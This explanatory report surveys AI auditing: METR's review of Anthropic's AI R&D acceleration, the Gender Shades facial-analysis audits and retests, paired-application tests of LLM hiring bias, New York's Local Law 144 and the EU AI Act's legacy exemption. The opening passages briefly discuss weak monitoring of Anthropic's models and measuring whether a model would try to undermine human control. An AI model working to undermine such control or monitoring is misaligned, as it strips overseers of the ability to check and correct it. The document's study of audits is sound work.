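Anthropic gave METR wider access in the autumn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had been made, and describe which important evidence it had to leave out.

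Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a laboratory speeds up its work would interest its competitors. But the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence it might otherwise have checked itself. That is better than trusting Anthropic's judgement alone, particularly as METR has been willing to disagree with the company. METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

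An audit of a company against its own commitments should bring out any dispute over whether the company has crossed its own threshold. Such a dispute is harder to settle if the threshold changes, and Anthropic's August report includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. There may have been good technical reasons for the update, but an auditor can at least record the old wording next to the new and judge the company against both.

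Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions whether such work should be called auditing yet. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore worries that people are talking about verification before the science can support it. The hiring tool is easier to audit because people already know how to calculate an impact ratio, even if they disagree about what ratio should pass.

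### Whether process audits are more than box-ticking

Defenders of process audits make two good arguments. An audit can prompt change before the auditor finds anything, as it did at AstraZeneca when managers began talking to their teams about principles some of them had ignored. It also needs less access to code and private data than a technical test, so more companies will agree to it. Mökander and Floridi add that a process audit can improve how a company builds its next systems. That helps new products, but it does much less for a product customers already use, unless the auditor also recommends correcting that product.

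Critics can object that a company has a lot of control over whether it passes an audit if it picks the auditor, baseline, scope and projects, then keeps the results private. Checklists make this worse because staff learn which answers are expected. Mökander and colleagues acknowledge the danger of measuring AI governance by whether the right procedures are in place. AstraZeneca's auditors reduced this danger by asking open questions and following up on the answers, but open questions make it harder to compare results across departments or years.

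A procedure can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter that helped protect against chemical and biological misuse. An auditor who asked only whether the company had such a filter could have recorded it as in place throughout that period.

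On balance, the charge of box-ticking is fair to audits that check only whether documents exist, but less fair to audits that follow particular decisions through the company, as METR's reviews did. METR found a counting error, weak monitoring and a possible breach of a threshold, which all bear on how far to trust Anthropic. Neither these reviews nor the AstraZeneca study gives evidence that auditing made a deployed system safer or fairer. The argument that auditors can manage with less access also looks weak, because confidential examples changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring.

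A company that wants to answer the critics can publish the main findings, pay for a return visit a year later, and let the auditor draw projects at random from a full inventory and check a few important figures against the source data. At the hiring tool's provider, for example, an auditor with an employer's records of applications and selections could recalculate the impact ratio in an afternoon and check whether the 0.80 in an internal report was correct.

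## Auditing the behaviour of products on sale

A product audit tests what an AI system does, using either records of its decisions or inputs chosen by the auditor. For example, an auditor can use an employer's records to recalculate the hiring tool's impact ratio. Chosen inputs are especially useful to outsiders, because anyone with access to a product can try them without the company's help.

### How a product audit works

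Suppose a campaign group wants to test the hiring tool, but no employer will share its records. The group writes a test set of 1,000 job applications and copies each one, changing only the name so that one version suggests a member of group A and the other a member of group B. The two applicants in each pair are equally qualified, so nobody has to judge who deserved an interview. The need for that judgement was the weak point in testing for equal opportunity.

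The group also needs a measure of error, such as the difference between the shares of A and B versions that the tool selects. This measure would not detect a tool that marks people down for career breaks, even if breaks are far more common in group B, because the tool would treat both copies alike. To find that fault, the group would have to vary the career breaks as well as the names.

Outsiders can test only what they can access. Anyone can open an account for many language models and image services, but a hiring tool's provider may sell only to employers. Auditors who pose as ordinary customers also risk breaching the provider's terms or, in the US, the federal law against computer hacking.

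The group can send its results to the provider before publishing them, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software. That gives the provider time to respond or fix the fault. Later the group can run the same test again to check whether the fault has been fixed.

### Gender Shades

The best-known product audit began with an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, used commercial software to track their faces. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the software worked so unreliably on darker skin that her team needed a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate the piece. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photos of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face in them, and the others consistently got her gender wrong.

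For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a new test set. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the faces in one existing set and 86.2% in another, so a product could score well on either while failing many people with darker skin. The researchers collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers called the first three lighter and the other three darker.

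In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++. The table gives the share of each group that the services misclassified.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
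| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column might have thought all three services were good enough to use. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set but 61% to 72% of the errors. For women with the darkest of the six skin types, two of the services were wrong more than 46% of the time, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

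Image quality was evidently not the main cause of the gap, although the European parliaments tended to publish sharper photos than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking separately at the 437 South African photos, which were sharp and evenly lit and included many lighter-skinned and many darker-skinned people. In these, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors, because the training data may also have lacked the women's facial shapes or their ways of presenting themselves as women.

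On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper with the company names removed. The results, including the names, became public in February 2018.

### The retest of August 2018

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three of the original companies had released new versions by then. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results of the first audit, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

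| | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |

The three companies did not achieve this by making their services worse for other people. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

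The companies reported larger improvements than Raji and Buolamwini's retest found. In June 2018 IBM (2018) announced a "nearly ten-fold decrease in error-rate" for facial analysis. It had tested its new model on its own imitation of the researchers' photo set and reported an error of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the original 34.7%. But IBM had counted only the answers in which the model was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer, as a customer's software might, and found that the error had only halved. Microsoft claimed a reduction of up to 20 times for people with darker skin, and the retest found a reduction of about 14 times for women in that group.

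The researchers' measure was also incomplete because it excluded any photo in which a service found no face. Failure to detect a face, the problem that had prompted Buolamwini's investigation, therefore could not lower a company's score.

### Whether publicity caused the improvement

Microsoft's case is the most convincing, because the company probably came as close as any would to admitting that an audit changed its product. When it announced its update in June 2018, it said that the improvement "addresses recent concerns" about errors on darker-skinned women, and it linked to the Gender Shades project. Its engineers had expanded their training and test data, and had collected more data focused specifically on skin tone, gender and age.

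The evidence that the audit prompted changes is weaker for IBM. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT Media Lab in February 2018 that his team had been working on the new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. If so, the work began around May or June 2017, about half a year before IBM received the results. Puri added that IBM had addressed her questions, including her benchmark, on its own initiative. The audit may therefore have influenced what IBM tested and announced more than its decision to build a new model. Megvii said little in English about its reasons.

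Amazon and Kairos make a poor comparison group because nobody tested them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 50% then, Amazon improved about as much as Microsoft without being named, but if the rate was already 31%, Amazon did not improve at all. The publicity had also reached Kairos, whose chief executive responded publicly to the first audit. Amazon had half a year to read about its competitors' problem and check for the same fault, yet its service still misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women. That fits the idea that companies respond mainly when someone names them, although Amazon may have been slow for other reasons.

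A company can also improve on a published test without improving elsewhere. The researchers had not given their photos to any company, but they had described them in enough detail for others to assemble a similar set, as IBM did. Official portraits are also easy test images, and a service that handles them well may do much worse on a poorly lit snapshot.

Progress on one task may not carry over to another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, including on whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

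The audit probably led Microsoft to fix its service sooner and to focus on the people for whom it worked worst. It is less clear how much the other two companies would have improved anyway. A better experiment would test 20 companies, publish the names of 10 chosen at random, and retest all 20 a year later. But the auditors would then be withholding what they knew about the other 10 products from the people using them.

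Even if publicity caused the whole improvement, the repair also made the products more accurate and so easier to sell. The case is therefore weak evidence that publicity would persuade a company to make a repair that loses it money.

### Why better accuracy did not settle whether to sell

Inaccurate face recognition can lead police to the wrong person, but improving its accuracy can also help them track people from one protest to the next. Some people who cited Gender Shades therefore wanted the technology to be used less rather than improved. Amazon shareholders, for example, cited the results when they asked the company to stop selling it to police. Responding to another critical audit, Amazon had argued that society should not outlaw a technology because some people could abuse it. That is a reasonable objection to a general ban, but a company still has to decide whether to sell to a particular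 customer who might abuse its product.

Improving accuracy also raised a problem of consent. To make up for the lack of variety in its data, IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from photos on Flickr. The people who posted the photos had allowed others to reuse them, but the people shown had never agreed to have their faces used to train face-recognition software.

In June 2020, during large protests for racial equality in the US, IBM left the facial-recognition market and shut down its service. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft banned use by US police the same month, and said it would keep the ban until there was a national law governing the technology. In 2022, Microsoft retired its gender classifier along with other Azure Face functions, even though the classifier had misclassified only 1.5% of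 darker-skinned women in the last test.

### A retest of news answers

A more recent retest covered AI assistants that answer questions about the news. In early 2025 the BBC published an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity that found frequent errors. Later that year it took part in a larger study organised by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In that study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the same four assistants in 14 languages. The German broadcaster DW reported that journalists reviewed the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

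The full results cannot be compared with the first audit, but the BBC's part can. In the BBC's part, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, according to the EBU. The remaining problems affected about half of Gemini's answers and about a third of those from each other assistant.

This is a real improvement in eight months, but it is even harder to credit to the audit than the changes to facial analysis. Both studies named all four products, so there were no unnamed ones to compare them with, and the companies were updating their assistants throughout the period. The choice of error measure matters here too. The chatbots described by Jordaan (2026) in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* would have passed a test that checked only facts, but they handled context so badly that they lent support to conspiracy theories.

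### Audits of language models as recruiters

Paired applications have become a common way to test language models for hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the role of a hiring manager. For each of 24,024 pairs of invented applicants to real US jobs, a model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each person should get a phone interview. The two applicants in a pair differed only in their names, one typically Black and the other typically white.

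The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. It made the same decision about both applicants in all the other pairs. The gap in favour of white names was therefore:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

In an earlier experiment, researchers sent invented applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names over white names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for this favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

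Gao and colleagues think that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected it and then brought some models close to neutral. OpenAI's models fit that account, since GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names in 2024 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference in 2026. But a single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a claim about its whole generation. Researchers had also published many similar tests by then, and this test can't show whether their criticism caused the change.

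The result may also depend on the task the software gives the model. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They found little or no bias, whether they used American names or Indian surnames associated with caste. They also had the models judge the same résumés in six ways, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two candidates, their order affected its choice.

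An employer could therefore buy two hiring tools built on the same model and get different results. Neither of these studies tested a hiring product that employers buy, with its own instructions, filters and cut-off scores. A provider can use the findings to identify possible problems in a model, but not to show that its own tool is free of them.

Some auditors try to narrow this difference. *RealityTest* (2026) asked 17 text models and six speech models directly whether they were AI, a basic test of transparency. It then retested the six best performers after adding the kind of instructions a deployer might give and after longer conversations. Other auditors test the finished product. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026).

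### How audits go out of date

For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini tested four language models as investors in September 2025. Each model received the same start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied. The name suggested a gender and an origin, and the university was either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. Facchini repeated the test a year later and again five weeks after that, making 248,400 requests in all.

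Every model favoured founders from elite universities every time. This preference may not be unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and could be relevant to an investor. Facchini used the preference because it was large and widespread enough to show whether an audit's result lasts.

| Model tested in 2025 | What happened to it | Average extra investment for elite graduates, 2025 | The same figure for its successor, 2026 |
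|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available; shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn on 14 May 2026 from the service Facchini had used | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Only DeepSeek's change passed Facchini's strictest statistical test. The gap between the model's funding rates for elite graduates and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, but among founders who got money, the gap in the average amount shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at investment amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen.

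GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four models that Facchini could test again under the same name. With identical prompts, the extra investment for elite graduates had fallen to €12,966 and an advantage for French names had disappeared. No single change was clear by the strictest standard, but the nine effects together had changed more than chance would easily explain. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had altered the model or only how the company ran it. Some results changed much faster; with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for example, the extra investment for elite graduates nearly doubled in five weeks.

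Customers get little protection from such changes. Facchini read the policies and contracts of the five developers in the study and of the company that hosted DeepSeek's models. The companies promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months for models of this kind but gave three months. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model, and announced this in its online change log.

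If the hiring tool's provider rents its model from one of these companies, the tool's fairness results could stop applying on a date that neither the provider nor the employer chose. Facchini recommends that developers identify the exact model version in every response, and that deployers repeat an audit whenever the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. Deployers would still need to run some tests of their own, because a developer can change the filters around a model or the computers it runs on without changing the version label.

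If a new model favoured one group as much as GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, a test with about 1,000 pairs of applications would detect the gap roughly four times out of five. Detecting a gap of 0.4 percentage points as reliably would take about 20,000 pairs, assuming the model treated the two applicants differently in 4% of pairs. An employer could run the smaller test after every update and leave the larger one to an occasional outside audit, if its contract allows testing with invented applicants.

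## What the law requires of systems already in use

Microsoft, IBM and Megvii improved their facial analysis although no law required them to test it. Laws now require testing for some AI products, and legislators have had to decide how to treat systems already on sale. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have a new bias audit every year for certain hiring tools, whether the tools are old or new. The European Union has written much broader rules for high-risk AI, but will exempt most systems sold before those rules take effect, unless someone significantly changes their design.

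### New York City's yearly audit

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to regulate "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three main duties. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool. The notice must list what the tool assesses and explain that candidates can ask for another selection process. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost almost $550,000.

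The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require the employer to act on a low ratio. The hypothetical hiring tool, with a ratio of 0.70, would comply as long as the employer published the figure. Rejected applicants could still complain of discrimination under a separate law, which another city agency enforces.

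Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. If an employer tells recruiters to weigh the score and the application form equally, the law doesn't cover the tool, even if the score settles most close cases. Outsiders have almost no way to check how much weight recruiters actually give the score. Industry lobbying helped shape this definition, according to research by Groves and colleagues summarised in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

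### What the audit leaves out

The required calculations cover only sex and race or ethnicity. An auditor need not look for discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy, although all three have long been a concern in hiring. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and in practice they often omit Native Americans and Pacific Islanders from the results.

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these, the law has the auditor count how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this can give a very different answer from the employer's real cut-off. Suppose the hiring tool works this way, with the same applicants as before:

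| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 | – |
| Scored above the median | 510 (51%) | 240 (48%) | 0.94 |
| Selected for interview | 300 (30%) | 105 (21%) | 0.70 |

The employer would publish 0.94 and comply with the law. The gap appears only near the top of the ranking, where it determines who gets an interview.

The published ratio may not describe the employer's own applicants, because auditors can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, including records for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not determine how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. If there are too few records, auditors can use invented "test data" instead. In one such audit, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so the results are probably unrelated to how the tool treats real people.

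### The audits that employers posted

In an early study, *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The researchers could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because an employer may have no covered tool or may have decided that its tool is not covered. They called this situation, in which a missing audit does not show whether an employer is complying, "null compliance".

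Several employers had posted the same audit, so the students' search produced 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios. Although 96% of these ratios were above 0.80, the reports averaged about 30 ratios each, and one low ratio may be enough to show a problem.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for audits from July 2023 until early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 employers and software vendors. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had posted an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to manage job applications. Not all such software meets the law's definition, but much of it ranks or filters applicants.

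| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.80 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date on which the employer began using the tool | 86% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |

All the ratios below 0.80 came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. A ratio above 1 should be impossible, since the law divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors seem to have disagreed about which groups could count as the highest, so readers can't safely compare their figures.

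Missing data matters more than any of these details. In one version of the earlier example, 100 of the 500 applicants in group B did not give their group, and the tool had selected 75 of the other 400. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far such gaps could move a result. If x applicants are missing from the records, a group's true selection rate must lie between:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

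The limits for group B are 75 ÷ 500 and 175 ÷ 500, or 15% and 35%. With group A's rate at 30%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.50 to 1.17. That range includes the true figure of 0.70, which is well inside it, but also ratios that would pass comfortably.

When the researchers applied this method to the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. This worst case assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question, which the researchers accept is unlikely. If the people with missing data resembled the others, the share would be 28%. Even the lower figure is a good reason for auditors to publish the possible range, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

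Some auditors and vendors drew bold conclusions from audits. One vendor wrote that an audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

The posted reports rarely show whether a tool is getting better or worse, which a yearly audit should at least do. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024. Some employers erased the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address. The reports often omitted the tool's version number, so a change in the ratio might come from a new model, different applicants or a different choice of records. Neither study identifies an employer that changed a tool because of its audit. Some employers may have done so privately, and an audit may have stopped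 others from buying a bad tool, but there is no published evidence of how often either happens.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli judged this enforcement ineffective in an audit (report 2024-N-6) covering the law's first two years, from July 2023 to June 2025.

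The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 possible violations, which nobody had yet fully investigated. Some companies may have had more than one. The Comptroller attributed the difference to the department's methods. The department's staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

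Complaints were also an unreliable source of cases. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller's office, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble detecting violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

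This gives employers a reason to post nothing, since a flawed audit gives the city something to examine and an employer without a posted audit may never attract attention. Gerchick and colleagues suggest requiring employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and having the city publish all audits in one place. Registration would make it easier to check that an employer's audit exists and is up to date. It would not help with employers that wrongly decide the law doesn't cover their tool, unless the city also inspected some of those employers.

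The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. The advice was reasonable, but they have an interest in employers taking it because they work for DCI Consulting, which sells the bias audits the law requires.

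Samuel Levine took over the department in 2026 with more money, more staff and a new data analysis unit. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher investigations and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine has also emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI. But the priorities WilmerHale describes are mostly consumer issues, such as hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in June 2025, and none seems to have become public since. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

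### The European Union's exemption for existing systems

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include tools for choosing job applicants and many systems used in education, migration and access to essential services. A provider has to manage the system's risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the rules before it goes on sale. Deployers also have duties, such as human oversight.

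These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Parliament approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

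The most important provision for deployed systems is Article 111, a legacy exemption. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption also covers deployers, so an employer with an old hiring tool would have no duty under these rules to oversee it, though EU laws on discrimination and data protection would still apply.

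The exemption applies to a type and model of system, and the Omnibus makes clear that individual copies do not need to qualify separately. Once a provider has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling the same model to new customers. If the hiring tool's provider signed its first European customer in November 2027 and 500 more over the next five years, the tool would be exempt for all 501, as long as the design stayed the same. A competitor that launched a similar tool in January 2028 would have to follow the full rules from its first sale.

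Article 111 treats other existing systems less generously:

| Existing system | On the market before | Must comply by |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system in a listed area, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | No date, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system in a product with EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 | No date, unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | The same dates | 2 August 2030 |
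| Part of a large EU database, such as those for visas and asylum | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI model | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026, for marking its output |

*Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date for EU databases, and another copy of *Article 111* gives the date for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The duties for these models differ from the high-risk rules and mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety.

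The last row of the table is a true retrofit deadline. Providers must mark what their systems generate in a form that software can detect. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, while existing ones had four more months. The Commission had proposed six months and the Parliament three, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Providers can usually mark output without rebuilding the model, which may explain why legislators thought a few months would be enough.

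The extra time did not apply to the Act's other transparency duties, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). From 2 August 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026), even a chatbot that had been on sale for years had to tell people that it was AI.

The legacy exemption also does not cover practices the Act bans altogether. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Providers of older generators may therefore have had to add filters or restrict what users can request, even if they had no other plans to redesign the product.

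### Whether old systems should be exempt

The first argument for the exemption is legal certainty. A company that launched a hiring tool in 2022 followed the law as it stood, and signed contracts and set prices accordingly. If new rules applied to that tool at once, the company might have to break its contracts or withdraw a product that employers relied on. The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the rules to whether standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates, so providers now know how long they have.

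Rebuilding an old system can also cost much more than building a new one to the same standard. The high-risk rules require providers to document how they designed the system and where the training data came from. If nobody kept that information, the provider may have to train a new model that it can document. A small provider might withdraw the tool instead, and employers might replace it with a worse one or with recruiters who have biases of their own.

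However, the exemption is a loophole for the systems that most need attention. An old hiring tool can wrongly reject as many people as a new one, and the date of the supplier's first sale makes no difference to the people rejected. The exemption also rewards providers for launching early and leaving the design unchanged. It has no end date for private companies, although legislators set a deadline of August 2030 for systems for public authorities.

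Some systems will lose the exemption fairly soon. The hiring tool may run on a rented language model, and Facchini found that developers retire such models quickly. Switching to a new model could well count as a significant design change. But a simple scoring formula on the provider's own computers could stay exempt for decades, and such formulas can also discriminate. The health-risk algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, for example, did not use a modern language model.

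Both arguments have merit, but they concern different duties. Documenting a ten-year-old training process may be impossible, whereas counting how many people a tool selects from each group requires only records of its recent decisions. New York's law shows that legislators can require this count for both old and new tools, even if the city has chosen a poor measure and enforced it weakly. The EU could have exempted old systems from design duties while still requiring providers and deployers to test the results. That would have answered most of the objection about cost and protected applicants much better.

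### How the exemption can discourage a repair

Suppose the hiring tool has been on sale in Europe since 2024, and in 2029 its provider finds that the impact ratio is 0.70. The provider wants to fix the tool but would lose the exemption if the repair counted as a significant change in design.

The Omnibus does not define "significant change". The original Act's introductory text treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the rules or alters its intended purpose. This definition fits legacy systems badly because they never had a conformity assessment. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which could make this clearer.

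Until then the provider has to guess whether a repair counts as a new design. Lowering the cut-off score for everyone probably doesn't. Having the model predict job performance instead of recruiters' opinions looks much more like a new design, and retraining on more varied data is somewhere in between. So the most thorough repairs may be the most likely to bring in the full rules. The successful repair of the health-risk algorithm, for example, changed what it was trained to predict.

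The earlier model of a company's decision can include this extra cost. Let r be the chance that the repair counts as a significant change, and D the cost of then meeting the full rules. The repair pays when:

C + r × D < (p − q) × L + K

In one of the earlier examples, the repair cost $1.5m and reduced the company's expected penalties by $2m, so it was worth making. If D is $1m and the provider estimates r at 40%, the total cost is $1.9m and the repair is still worth making. At 60%, the total is $2.1m and it is not. The tool, the fault and the applicants are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how the provider's lawyers read two words in Article 111.

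Article 111 counts only changes made from 2 December 2027 onwards, so a provider that repairs the fault before then keeps the exemption. This gives providers a reason to look for faults and fix them over the next year. After that, a repair could end the exemption, which discourages providers from looking for faults or fixing them, and some faults will appear only later, as applicants and jobs change.

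The Omnibus also makes such faults easier to find. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. Among other conditions, the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias and must not pass the data to anyone else. The ban on sharing could cause trouble for the hiring tool, because its provider would need the employer's records. The article also creates no new duty to look for bias outside the high-risk rules, so a provider that expects a repair to be expensive may choose not to look.

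The prospect of losing the exemption does not always deter a provider from repairing its tool. A provider that plans to redesign its tool in 2030 will have to meet the full rules then, so an earlier repair only brings the cost of compliance forward. Customers may also demand a tool that meets the rules even if the law exempts it. If a repair does bring the tool under the rules, applicants benefit from both the repair and the protections in the rules.

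Legislators could remove the disincentive by letting providers correct bias without losing the exemption, but providers would then be tempted to describe other changes as corrections. An end date for private systems, like the one for public authorities, would probably work better. If every provider had to comply with the full rules by 2030, avoiding a repair in 2029 would delay compliance by only a year.

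### Remedies after harm

US authorities and courts can also act against a deployed system under laws that are much older than AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, used such laws against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in mostly Black and Asian areas. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers who had done nothing wrong, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC said that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The company disputed the allegations but agreed to settle.

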